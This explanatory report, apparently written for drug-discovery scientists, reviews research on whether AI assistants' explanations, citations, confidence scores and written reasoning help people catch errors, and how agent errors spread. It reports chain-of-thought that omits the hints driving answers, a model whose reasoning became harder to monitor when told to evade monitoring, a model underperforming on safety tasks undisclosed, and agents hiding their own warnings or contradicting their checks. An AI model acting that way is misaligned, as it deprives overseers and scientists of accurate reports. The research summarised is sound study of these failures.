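LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simpler model around one prediction, as Drapeau explains. The software makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's readings, records the prediction for each, and fits a simple formula that gives most weight to the copies closest to the original. Because the alterations are random, a second run can rank the genes differently. Some copies may also combine readings in ways that no real tissue would.

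### When two genes rise and fall together

Omics data often contain strongly correlated measurements because cells switch many genes on and off in groups. Suppose genes A and B always have the same reading, and the risk score rises by two points for each unit of that reading. Training could produce a model that uses only A, only B, or both equally. All three models would make identical predictions for every patient in the study.

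Take a patient whose readings for both genes are three units above average. Every model gives a score six points above average, but the credit depends on the model and on how the software fills in a missing gene:

| Model | Credit if the software fills in each gene independently | Credit if it estimates one gene from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × A | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |
| 2 × B | A gets 0, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |
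| A + B | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

When the software fills in the two genes' values independently, all the credit can move from one gene to the other just because training produced a different model. Dropping a single patient could cause this. When the software estimates one gene's value from the other's, the credit stays the same, but gene B gets half of it even if the model ignores B.

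Splitting credit among correlated genes can also hide their combined importance. If ten correlated genes share six points, each gets 0.6, and an unrelated gene with one point ranks above all of them. A scientist who sees only the top of the list would miss the biological process that most affects the model's predictions. Computing one value for the whole group avoids this. Retraining the model several times shows which rankings are stable.

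None of these numbers establishes a cause. Suppose gene A damages the liver, while gene B, its neighbor on the chromosome, switches on at the same time but does no damage. A model that uses only B would still predict liver damage well, and the scores would attribute its predictions entirely to B. But a drug that blocks B would not prevent the damage. The same problem applies to the false 1.6-fold difference in the previous section, which came from the laboratory's batches. A model trained on that data could rank the affected gene first, and SHAP would correctly show that the model depends on it.

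### Citations, code and data lineage

A quoted passage is one of the easiest explanations to check, but it helps only if somebody reads it. Assistants often cite real papers that don't support the claim, so a citation that nobody has opened is weak evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people often didn't check sources they had to click on. Other research it cites found that people engaged more with evidence shown in place, for example under a dropdown button.

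Many products make it harder than necessary to check a value against its source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine assistants and concluded that designs often treat references as "static decorations". For row 143, a better design would show the source sentence containing the heart measurement next to the value, with the species and page number.

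In one approach, a language model translates a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes this as faithful by construction, because the program actually produced the answer. Prose explanations lack this advantage, but the approach doesn't work for questions that nobody can write as a program, such as whether one careful study outweighs three weak ones.

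Data lineage is the record of which files, versions and steps produced a value. If row 12 of the target table shows a twofold difference, its lineage might lead back through a table of normalised readings to raw files for only 22 of the 24 samples. The scientist can then ask what happened to the other two. Neither code nor lineage shows why the agent chose that analysis, and analyses it tried and discarded appear only if the system saved them.

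Working code can also make people too confident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. Some assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct because it had passed its automated tests.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If 150 of the 200 rows have a perfectly calibrated score of 90%, about 15 of them are wrong, but a scientist can't tell from the score which ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report the same limitation in earlier research on conventional AI, where confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

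Language models add another difficulty, because the probability they give to the next piece of text isn't the probability that the claim is true. A model may give "The gene is barely active in the heart" a high probability simply because many papers contain similar sentences. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) conclude that current language models can't produce reliable uncertainty estimates, although they see promise in comparing repeated samples of a model's output.

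A confidence score can still help a scientist decide what to read first, provided they also check some of the high-scoring rows. Before using the score, they should find out where it came from, because "high confidence" might mean that ten runs agreed or only that the model wrote those words.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it gives a good reason for an answer, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies every factor that causally mattered and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision.

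Suppose a scientist's request includes the remark "we expect this gene to be quiet in the heart". The assistant answers that the gene is barely active there and cites three studies that found low activity. The studies exist, and the explanation is plausible. But if the assistant gives the opposite answer when someone deletes the remark, then the remark influenced the original answer and the explanation left that out.

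The scientist can check row 143 by reading the papers, even if the explanation is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters more for the other 199 rows. If the remark swayed row 143, similar remarks may have swayed other rows, and an explanation that omits the remark gives the scientist no reason to check them. People also can't easily tell unfaithful explanations from genuine ones. In research that Palod and colleagues cite, people who saw one answer at a time rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with genuine ones.

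The most direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built software that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had misled the model, which had not followed the arithmetic.

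This kind of investigation cost about $1 to $2. A team could do a simple version by hand for its most important rows, deleting a suspect sentence and asking the question ten more times.

### Does written reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B", and select the cases in which the answer switches to B. The hint evidently mattered in those cases, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention it.

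Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, on models that are now old. According to Young, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. That could matter in a long session, where an assistant's early mistake becomes part of the material it works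 from.

The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. These words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so a scientist may not see the part that mentions the hint.

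Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran an experiment closer to the life sciences in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a fabricated medical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion.

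On a subset of 1,153 questions, the reasoning mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. The final answers mentioned it in only 7% to 90% of cases, and least often when the sentence was a bare assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model try to detect the corrupted decisions. With some guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's reasoning, with 5% false alarms. It never caught more than 32% from the answers alone.

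Scientists can reduce the influence of their own opinions on an AI assistant's answer by leaving those opinions out of the request. This takes no extra effort and works better than checking the answer for signs of influence afterwards.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that an omission may reflect a limited computing budget, which would make the text incomplete rather than false. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning deceptive, but reviewers can miss an error as easily with an incomplete explanation as with a false one.

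Even a complete record of a model's reasoning doesn't show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models many times from each point in their reasoning about maths problems and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences looked like equally routine self-checks, but one made no difference, while in the other the model found a sign error, which raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. A toxicologist skimming ten pages of reasoning will probably also have trouble finding the crucial step.

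Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks need. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the change "a substantial decrease" and adding that Astra can now do many more tasks without any written reasoning.

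For an ordinary drug-target question, the shorter reasoning is probably the bigger concern, since nobody is asking the assistant to hide anything. If the model can settle row 143 without writing any steps, the scientist has no reasoning to read. The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to reason in a monitorable way made their reasoning easier to monitor in several settings, though nobody yet knows how well the gains last through further training.

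### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Research on AI systems from before language models became common was discouraging. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either alone, because explanations rarely let anyone verify the AI's answer.

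If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation should help when it makes the answer easier to check. Most people would need several minutes to confirm that 2,021 isn't prime. Given the explanation "43 × 47", they could confirm it in seconds, and they would notice if the multiplication were wrong. The explanation "2,021 lacks the typical properties of a prime" wouldn't help them check.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this idea. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The questions test reasoning about a printed text, so a reader can compare an explanation with that text. Explanations from a language model raised agreement with correct AI predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%. They also raised the share of wrong predictions that people overcame from 27.5% to 47.5%, which is still less than half. Overall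 accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5% with explanations, but it was 47.0% when people saw the AI's probabilities instead.

Factual questions are different, because the reader needs outside information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with an answer from an imaginary assistant that was right half the time.

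| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, providing sources without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points. Adding an explanation removed most of that benefit, and a typical AI research assistant provides both. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because the study used questions that most people get wrong.

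Only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on a source. When the assistant was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The sources were all real and mostly accurate. Poorer citations would help careful readers less, and they might be just as reassuring to people who don't check them.

Visible contradictions also helped people find errors. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves, including one that stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This suggests that an assistant should keep disagreements visible. If three papers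 report that a gene is 1.2, 1.5 and 3.3 times as active in diseased tissue, a row that gives only the twofold average hides the disagreement that would make a scientist look closer.

Palod and colleagues tested what happens when people can't check at all. They gave hard science and maths problems to high-school graduates, 25 in each group, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. From the accuracy figures they report, one can work out how many answers of each kind people accepted:

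| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' description of reasoning texts as persuasive but not informative seems too strong, because people who saw the reasoning judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer. But the whole gain came from accepting more right answers. People who saw the reasoning also accepted slightly more wrong answers, which are the ones a reviewer in drug safety needs to catch. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong ones, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of six points could easily be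 chance. A scientist can still easily ask the assistant for the best evidence against row 143 before accepting it.

Few studies have looked at scientists, and there seems to be no controlled experiment that counts how many errors life scientists catch with and without explanations. The closest is *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. The interface it tested, also called PaperTrail, splits the model's answer and the papers into separate claims, then shows which claims have support, which don't, and what the answer left out. The comparison interface showed ordinary citations.

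The researchers trusted the language model significantly less after using PaperTrail but didn't edit its text more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this partly to time pressure and the mental effort of the task. The amount of editing is only a rough measure of whether people caught errors, because some of the unchanged text may have been fine. Still, the result suggests that showing scientists more evidence isn't enough if they have no time to act on it.

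### Can language models meet clauses 8 and 9 of Annex 22?

Two clauses of Europe's draft Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, depend on explanations of this kind. Under clause 8, a system should record which features contributed to a classification, using methods such as SHAP or LIME. Under clause 8.2, someone reviews those features before approving the test results, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Under clause 9, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction, with a suggested threshold below which the outcome becomes "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer.

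Clause 8 could have helped with the deviation-rating tool described earlier, which underrated problems at a packaging site. Feature attribution might well have shown that the word "sterile" raised the tool's ratings. Before the company lost months to the mistake, a reviewer who saw that could have asked how the tool would rate problems at a site that never uses the word.

Drapeau doubts that language models can meet either clause. A model asked to explain an answer only generates more text, which may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Its probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the claim is true, so a threshold based on them could miss errors that are fluently worded. The hint experiments support the point about explanations, and Ibrahim and colleagues support the point about confidence.

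For clause 8, a company could remove one input at a time and see whether the classification changes, much as Karvonen and colleagues did, instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. A classification based on ten passages would need ten tests, or 300 runs if the company repeats each test 30 times to allow for random variation.

This simple version has the same weakness with related inputs as SHAP has with correlated genes. If two passages report the same measurement, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Shapley values would give each passage half the credit, but an exact calculation needs all 1,024 combinations of ten passages. Sampling some combinations would probably be good enough for a classification with a few categories.

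Looking inside the model doesn't offer an easy alternative yet. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. Compared with reading the conversation alone, none of them improved predictions of whether changing the input would change the model's behaviour. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers deliberately trained a model to hide something.

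For clause 9, the company could measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated runs agree. Suppose it runs a fixed model ten times on each of 500 old deviation reports that experts have rated. All ten runs agree on 400 reports, and 396 of those ratings are correct. The company could then accept unanimous ratings, with an expected error rate of about 1%, and send everything else to a person as "undecided".

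That error rate would apply only to reports like the 500 in the test. At the packaging site, ten runs could all give the same wrong rating every time. A conventional classifier has this problem too, so it isn't a reason to bar language models in particular. Unannounced changes to hosted models remain a better reason for barring them.

So the claim that language models can't meet these clauses seems too broad. A model the company controls could probably meet them for a narrow task with fixed categories, if the company tests the explanations and scores from outside. Meeting them would be much harder for something like the target table. Its 200 claims don't share a set of categories, the assistant drew them from thousands of papers, and a threshold that works for claims about tissue activity might not work for claims about side effects.

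## Why do scientists accept wrong results?

In Kim and colleagues' study, people agreed with most of an assistant's wrong answers, regardless of what accompanied them. Some of this was over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output when the person could have found the error. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, so a scientist who distrusts the assistant but signs its table to meet a deadline is still over-relying on it.

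### Measuring over-reliance

To measure this, a company needs both the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 20 of the 200 rows in the target table are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 20 rows.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows rejected (of 20) | 18 | 2 |
| Right rows rejected (of 180) | 2 | 18 |
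| Overall agreement with the assistant | 90% | 90% |
| Share of wrong rows accepted | 10% | 90% |
| Share of right rows rejected | 1% | 10% |

Both reviewers agree with the assistant 90% of the time, but A's finished table contains two errors and B's contains 18. B did no better than someone picking the rows at random. For drug-safety work, Stockton and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, but that measure doesn't distinguish A from B either.

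Calculating these figures requires knowing which rows are wrong, so the usual method is to plant errors. Planting only a handful isn't enough, because a reviewer who catches all ten planted errors may still miss as many as 26% of such errors in general. A reviewer with that miss rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10).

The count should also leave out errors that the reviewer could not have found. If the assistant discarded six papers that contradict row 143 and the reviewer sees only the three it cites, signing the row isn't over-reliance. The row is still wrong, but the fault is in what the company gave the reviewer.

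### Trained physicians and faulty advice

The most direct experiment with a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

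Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with some faulty advice.

These scores seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received correct advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably even larger.

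The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Another experiment suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Automation bias of this kind is much older than language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases where automated heart-trace readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

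All of these participants were clinicians. The evidence from research and drug development is less direct but supports the same conclusion. The 26 researchers who used PaperTrail trusted the language model less but didn't edit its text more. The quality team in Bhandari's case approved months of risk ratings that were too low. In the preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed, most of the invented references remained after peer review, although a reviewer could have found many of them with a web search.

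Scientists can often spend a day on a question that a physician in the trial had about 12 minutes to answer. The extra time could help them, but they get much less of the feedback that would teach them when to doubt an assistant. Physicians sometimes learn within weeks that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas a bad drug target may take years to fail, and by then nobody may connect the failure to one row of an old table.

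### Why people stop checking

Errors are rare. If 1% of the rows in a 200-row table are wrong, a reviewer who spends 17 hours comparing every row with its source will find two mistakes, or one every eight and a half hours. After a few tables like that, accepting every row without checking starts to look reasonable, since 99% of them are right. O'Connell raises this concern about drug manufacturing in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, where more reliable systems may make rare but critical flaws harder to catch.

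Checking a row against its paper also takes about five minutes, while ticking it takes a second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong outputs. In the target table, the rows that combine protein data with several old toxicology reports would therefore get the least checking, although an assistant has the most chances to make a mistake in them.

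A deadline makes this worse. A reviewer with one eight-hour day for 200 rows has 2.4 minutes per row, about half the time the comparison takes, so they have to skip or skim some rows. Many agents also interrupt repeatedly to ask for permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Scientists may accept wrong results partly because fluent text and tidy tables look finished. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. When a person wrote the work, polish is at least weak evidence of care, since someone who formats 200 rows consistently has probably looked at them. But a language model produces the same polish whether or not the content is right. It's hard to know how much of the problem this explains.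 The trial in Pakistan, for instance, didn't compare fluent errors with clumsy ones.

The first answer a person sees can anchor their own. People agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming a view, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. A toxicologist who has read "barely active in the heart" will probably look for that finding in the three papers, and may read an ambiguous measurement as confirming it. This effect is stronger if the answer is also the one the team hoped for, and language models tend to agree with their users.

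Forming a view first doesn't seem to fully protect people from accepting wrong results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis, then tried again after seeing a model's output. When that output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't help. This evidence is weak because an unchanged answer may mean the physician rightly ignored the model, and the estimated effect has a very large margin of error.

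### Does skill fade with disuse?

A scientist who stops extracting data from papers may gradually lose the ability to notice wrong extractions. The best-known evidence for this kind of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

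The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that should have raised the rate. A bigger problem is that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. If they hurried through examinations without AI, the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. Zhou also mentions a separate experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the image when the software was on, which could plausibly weaken a habit of searching.

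A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
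| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced group's apparent gain nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Individual results varied a lot. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the last figure is based on only 47 examinations.

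The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and its margin of error allows a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that in an earlier trial, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, so a doctor who had stopped looking carefully for tiny growths might show no decline by the Norwegian measure. Sánchez seems about right to class the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

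It's even less certain that skills such as judging a toxicology paper fade after months of using an assistant. Losing a skill matters less when the tool is nearly always right. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast AI with calculators, which made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic but rarely give a wrong answer. A scientist who can no longer spot a bad extraction can't rely on an AI assistant to be right as often.

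### What a score, an empty cell or a ranking hides

Structured insights add problems that prose has less often or not at all. A score can hide disagreement between sources. If an assistant rates three studies of one gene's safety at 0.7 each, the average is 0.7. If it rates three studies of a second gene at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the average is also 0.7. Both genes get the same score in the table, but one study of the second gene found serious trouble, and a scientist would want to read that study first.

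Scientists can mistake an empty table cell for evidence that an effect is absent. A blank under "liver toxicity" could mean that good studies looked and found nothing, that nobody has looked, or that the assistant found a report and discarded it. Even "no effect found" may mean little. If a harm appears in one animal in 20, there is about a 21% chance (0.95^30) that a study of 30 animals will include no cases. IPT's *Agentic AI Systems*, an article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine, points out that databases routinely lose details such as dosing schedules, and that an AI system can't ask about missing information.

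A value that an AI system made up can be worse than a missing one. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) interviews Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University. Burger worries less about an invented discovery that stands out than about real measurements that a generative model distorts during a long workflow, for example while filling in missing values. The investigator will have trouble noticing this without deeply understanding how the model worked.

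A ranking doesn't show how close the candidates' scores were. Suppose the assistant scores three possible targets at 0.81, 0.80 and 0.55. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that the first target is really better than the second is about 56%. The chance that it's better than the third is over 99.9%. A list numbered 1, 2 and 3 makes the two gaps look the same, so a company might spend two years on the first target without considering the second.

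An agent's ranking can also contradict its own checks. *Crucible* (2026), a test of agents in working chemistry software, includes a case in which a tool reported that a proposed compound had the wrong molecular formula. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, still ranked that compound first as the "most plausible real compound" and put the one with the correct formula second. A chemist who received only the ranking would have no reason to suspect that the top compound had failed a basic test.

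Summary figures have a related weakness, because they can stay the same while the items behind them change. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agent Biomni selected compounds for laboratory testing. Software first predicted how likely each of 2,009 compounds was to block hERG, a heart-cell channel that can disturb the heartbeat when blocked. The agent then listed the 402 with the highest scores.

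The researchers compared eight saved runs of the prediction software with a healthy reference run. In six of the eight, the agent's list contained different compounds. But every swap replaced one known blocker with another, so the list always contained 351 known blockers. A reviewer who compared the totals would have concluded that nothing had changed. For the compounds that dropped off the list, it could mean that nobody measures their effect on the heart. (In another set of eight runs, the list didn't change at all.)

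### People also reject correct advice

Warning people about AI errors won't necessarily help, because they can also trust an assistant too little. In Kim's study, participants who saw only an answer failed to agree with about a third of the correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations, sometimes because they have seen the system make a mistake.

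A randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), published as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, may show the same thing. Half of its 50 physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

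The physicians with access left most of that advantage unused, but the scores don't show why. Some may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it, while others may have asked the model too narrow a question to receive it.

For the target team, rejecting a correct row can do as much harm as accepting a wrong one. If the assistant correctly reports that blocking the gene damages the heart and a toxicologist dismisses the row as a hallucination, the company loses the warning. A campaign to make reviewers more sceptical could lead Reviewer B to reject 40 rows at random, which would catch two more errors but discard 18 more correct rows. Some kinds of help do seem to improve judgement overall. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, accuracy ratings from three other models raised scores by 7.6 points when half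 of the advice was wrong.

### How one error spreads

An agent's answer often depends on a chain of earlier answers. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With 20 steps, that falls to about 36%.

The estimate that 60% of runs are entirely correct is rough because it assumes errors are independent, and real errors aren't. If the same difficult questions cause errors at every step, the errors cluster in a few runs, and up to 95% of runs could be entirely correct. If errors never occur in the same run, only 50% could be entirely correct. Some errors are also harmless, and later steps correct others.

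*Mozi* (2026), which proposes a more controlled agent for drug discovery, explains why the early steps matter most. The work involves choosing a target, finding molecules that act on it, and improving those molecules, with each stage building on the previous result. If the agent picks a protein variant unrelated to the disease, all the later computation is worthless, however well the agent does it.

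In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) reports a case in which a chemistry agent asked whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). The agent got the answer wrong and based its next steps on it. The question was ordinary, and a toxicologist could probably have checked the answer in a few minutes if the agent had stopped there.

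Suppose the same thing happened with the target table. The assistant wrongly records that drugs acting on the gene have no known liver effects. It therefore doesn't search for papers on liver damage, leaves liver enzymes off its list of suggested measurements, gives the gene a high safety score and ranks it first. A reviewer now sees four entries that all come from one mistake but look like independent evidence. Because the entries are consistent, the reviewer is less likely to question them.

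Other chemistry agents have failed in similar ways. *ChemOrch* (2025) found that when a model gave a tool an invalid text string for a molecule, the error could spoil every later step. AstraZeneca's developers had trouble with such strings too. In an example from *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an agent predicted the wrong product of a reaction, then kept retrying its questions about that product's properties instead of reconsidering the prediction. The paper uses this example to promote a different kind of model, so the example is weak evidence of how common the failure is.

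An agent may fill a gap in its evidence with a guess even when it has recognised the gap. In another *Crucible* case, a tool rejected four of the eight energy calculations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had planned. The agent noted in its log that the remaining results were "not enough" for its method. It then estimated the missing energy from a different shape of the same molecule and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the correct value. The submitted answer was only the number, without the warning from the log. Models also do not always disclose poor work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research tasks without saying so.

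Burger's distinction between an idea to test and data used as evidence helps show where such a chain ends. If the agent's ranking only decides which gene a laboratory tests first, the experiment will probably expose a bad choice, although a good target ranked last may never be tested. But when the agent's output replaces a measurement, later experiments may never check it. Row 143 replaces a measurement in this way when a company uses it to justify leaving heart monitoring out of a trial.

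### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make human oversight worse the more people use them. An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow, so scientists go from doing the analysis to approving it. With less practice, they lose skill and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are poorly prepared for the rare occasions when they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a newer worry, that developers may train future models on these careless approvals, reinforcing the problem.

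AI agents can do more work than a person could watch. The 950 Claude agents that searched viral DNA for 21 hours did nearly 20,000 hours of work between them, which would take one person almost ten years to watch at 40 hours a week. But scientists can review a result without watching every step, as laboratory heads already do. They need to see the steps on which the conclusion depends, and current agents are not very good at pointing those out.

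The claim about skill has weaker support because the colonoscopy results conflict. Much of the evidence on agents comes from software developers, who can run the code to see if it works. Scientists who review a target table usually have no equivalent test, so they might do worse, but that's a guess.

The best evidence against a general decline comes from breast-cancer screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two people, the standard method. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

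AI is probably better suited to cancer screening than to drug-target research, because the task is the same for every scan and the programme eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed. Sánchez finds benefits in bounded detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis, where the evidence comes from a single trial by Goh and colleagues. Choosing a drug target seems more like open-ended diagnosis, while screening 9,060 abstracts is more like reading scans.

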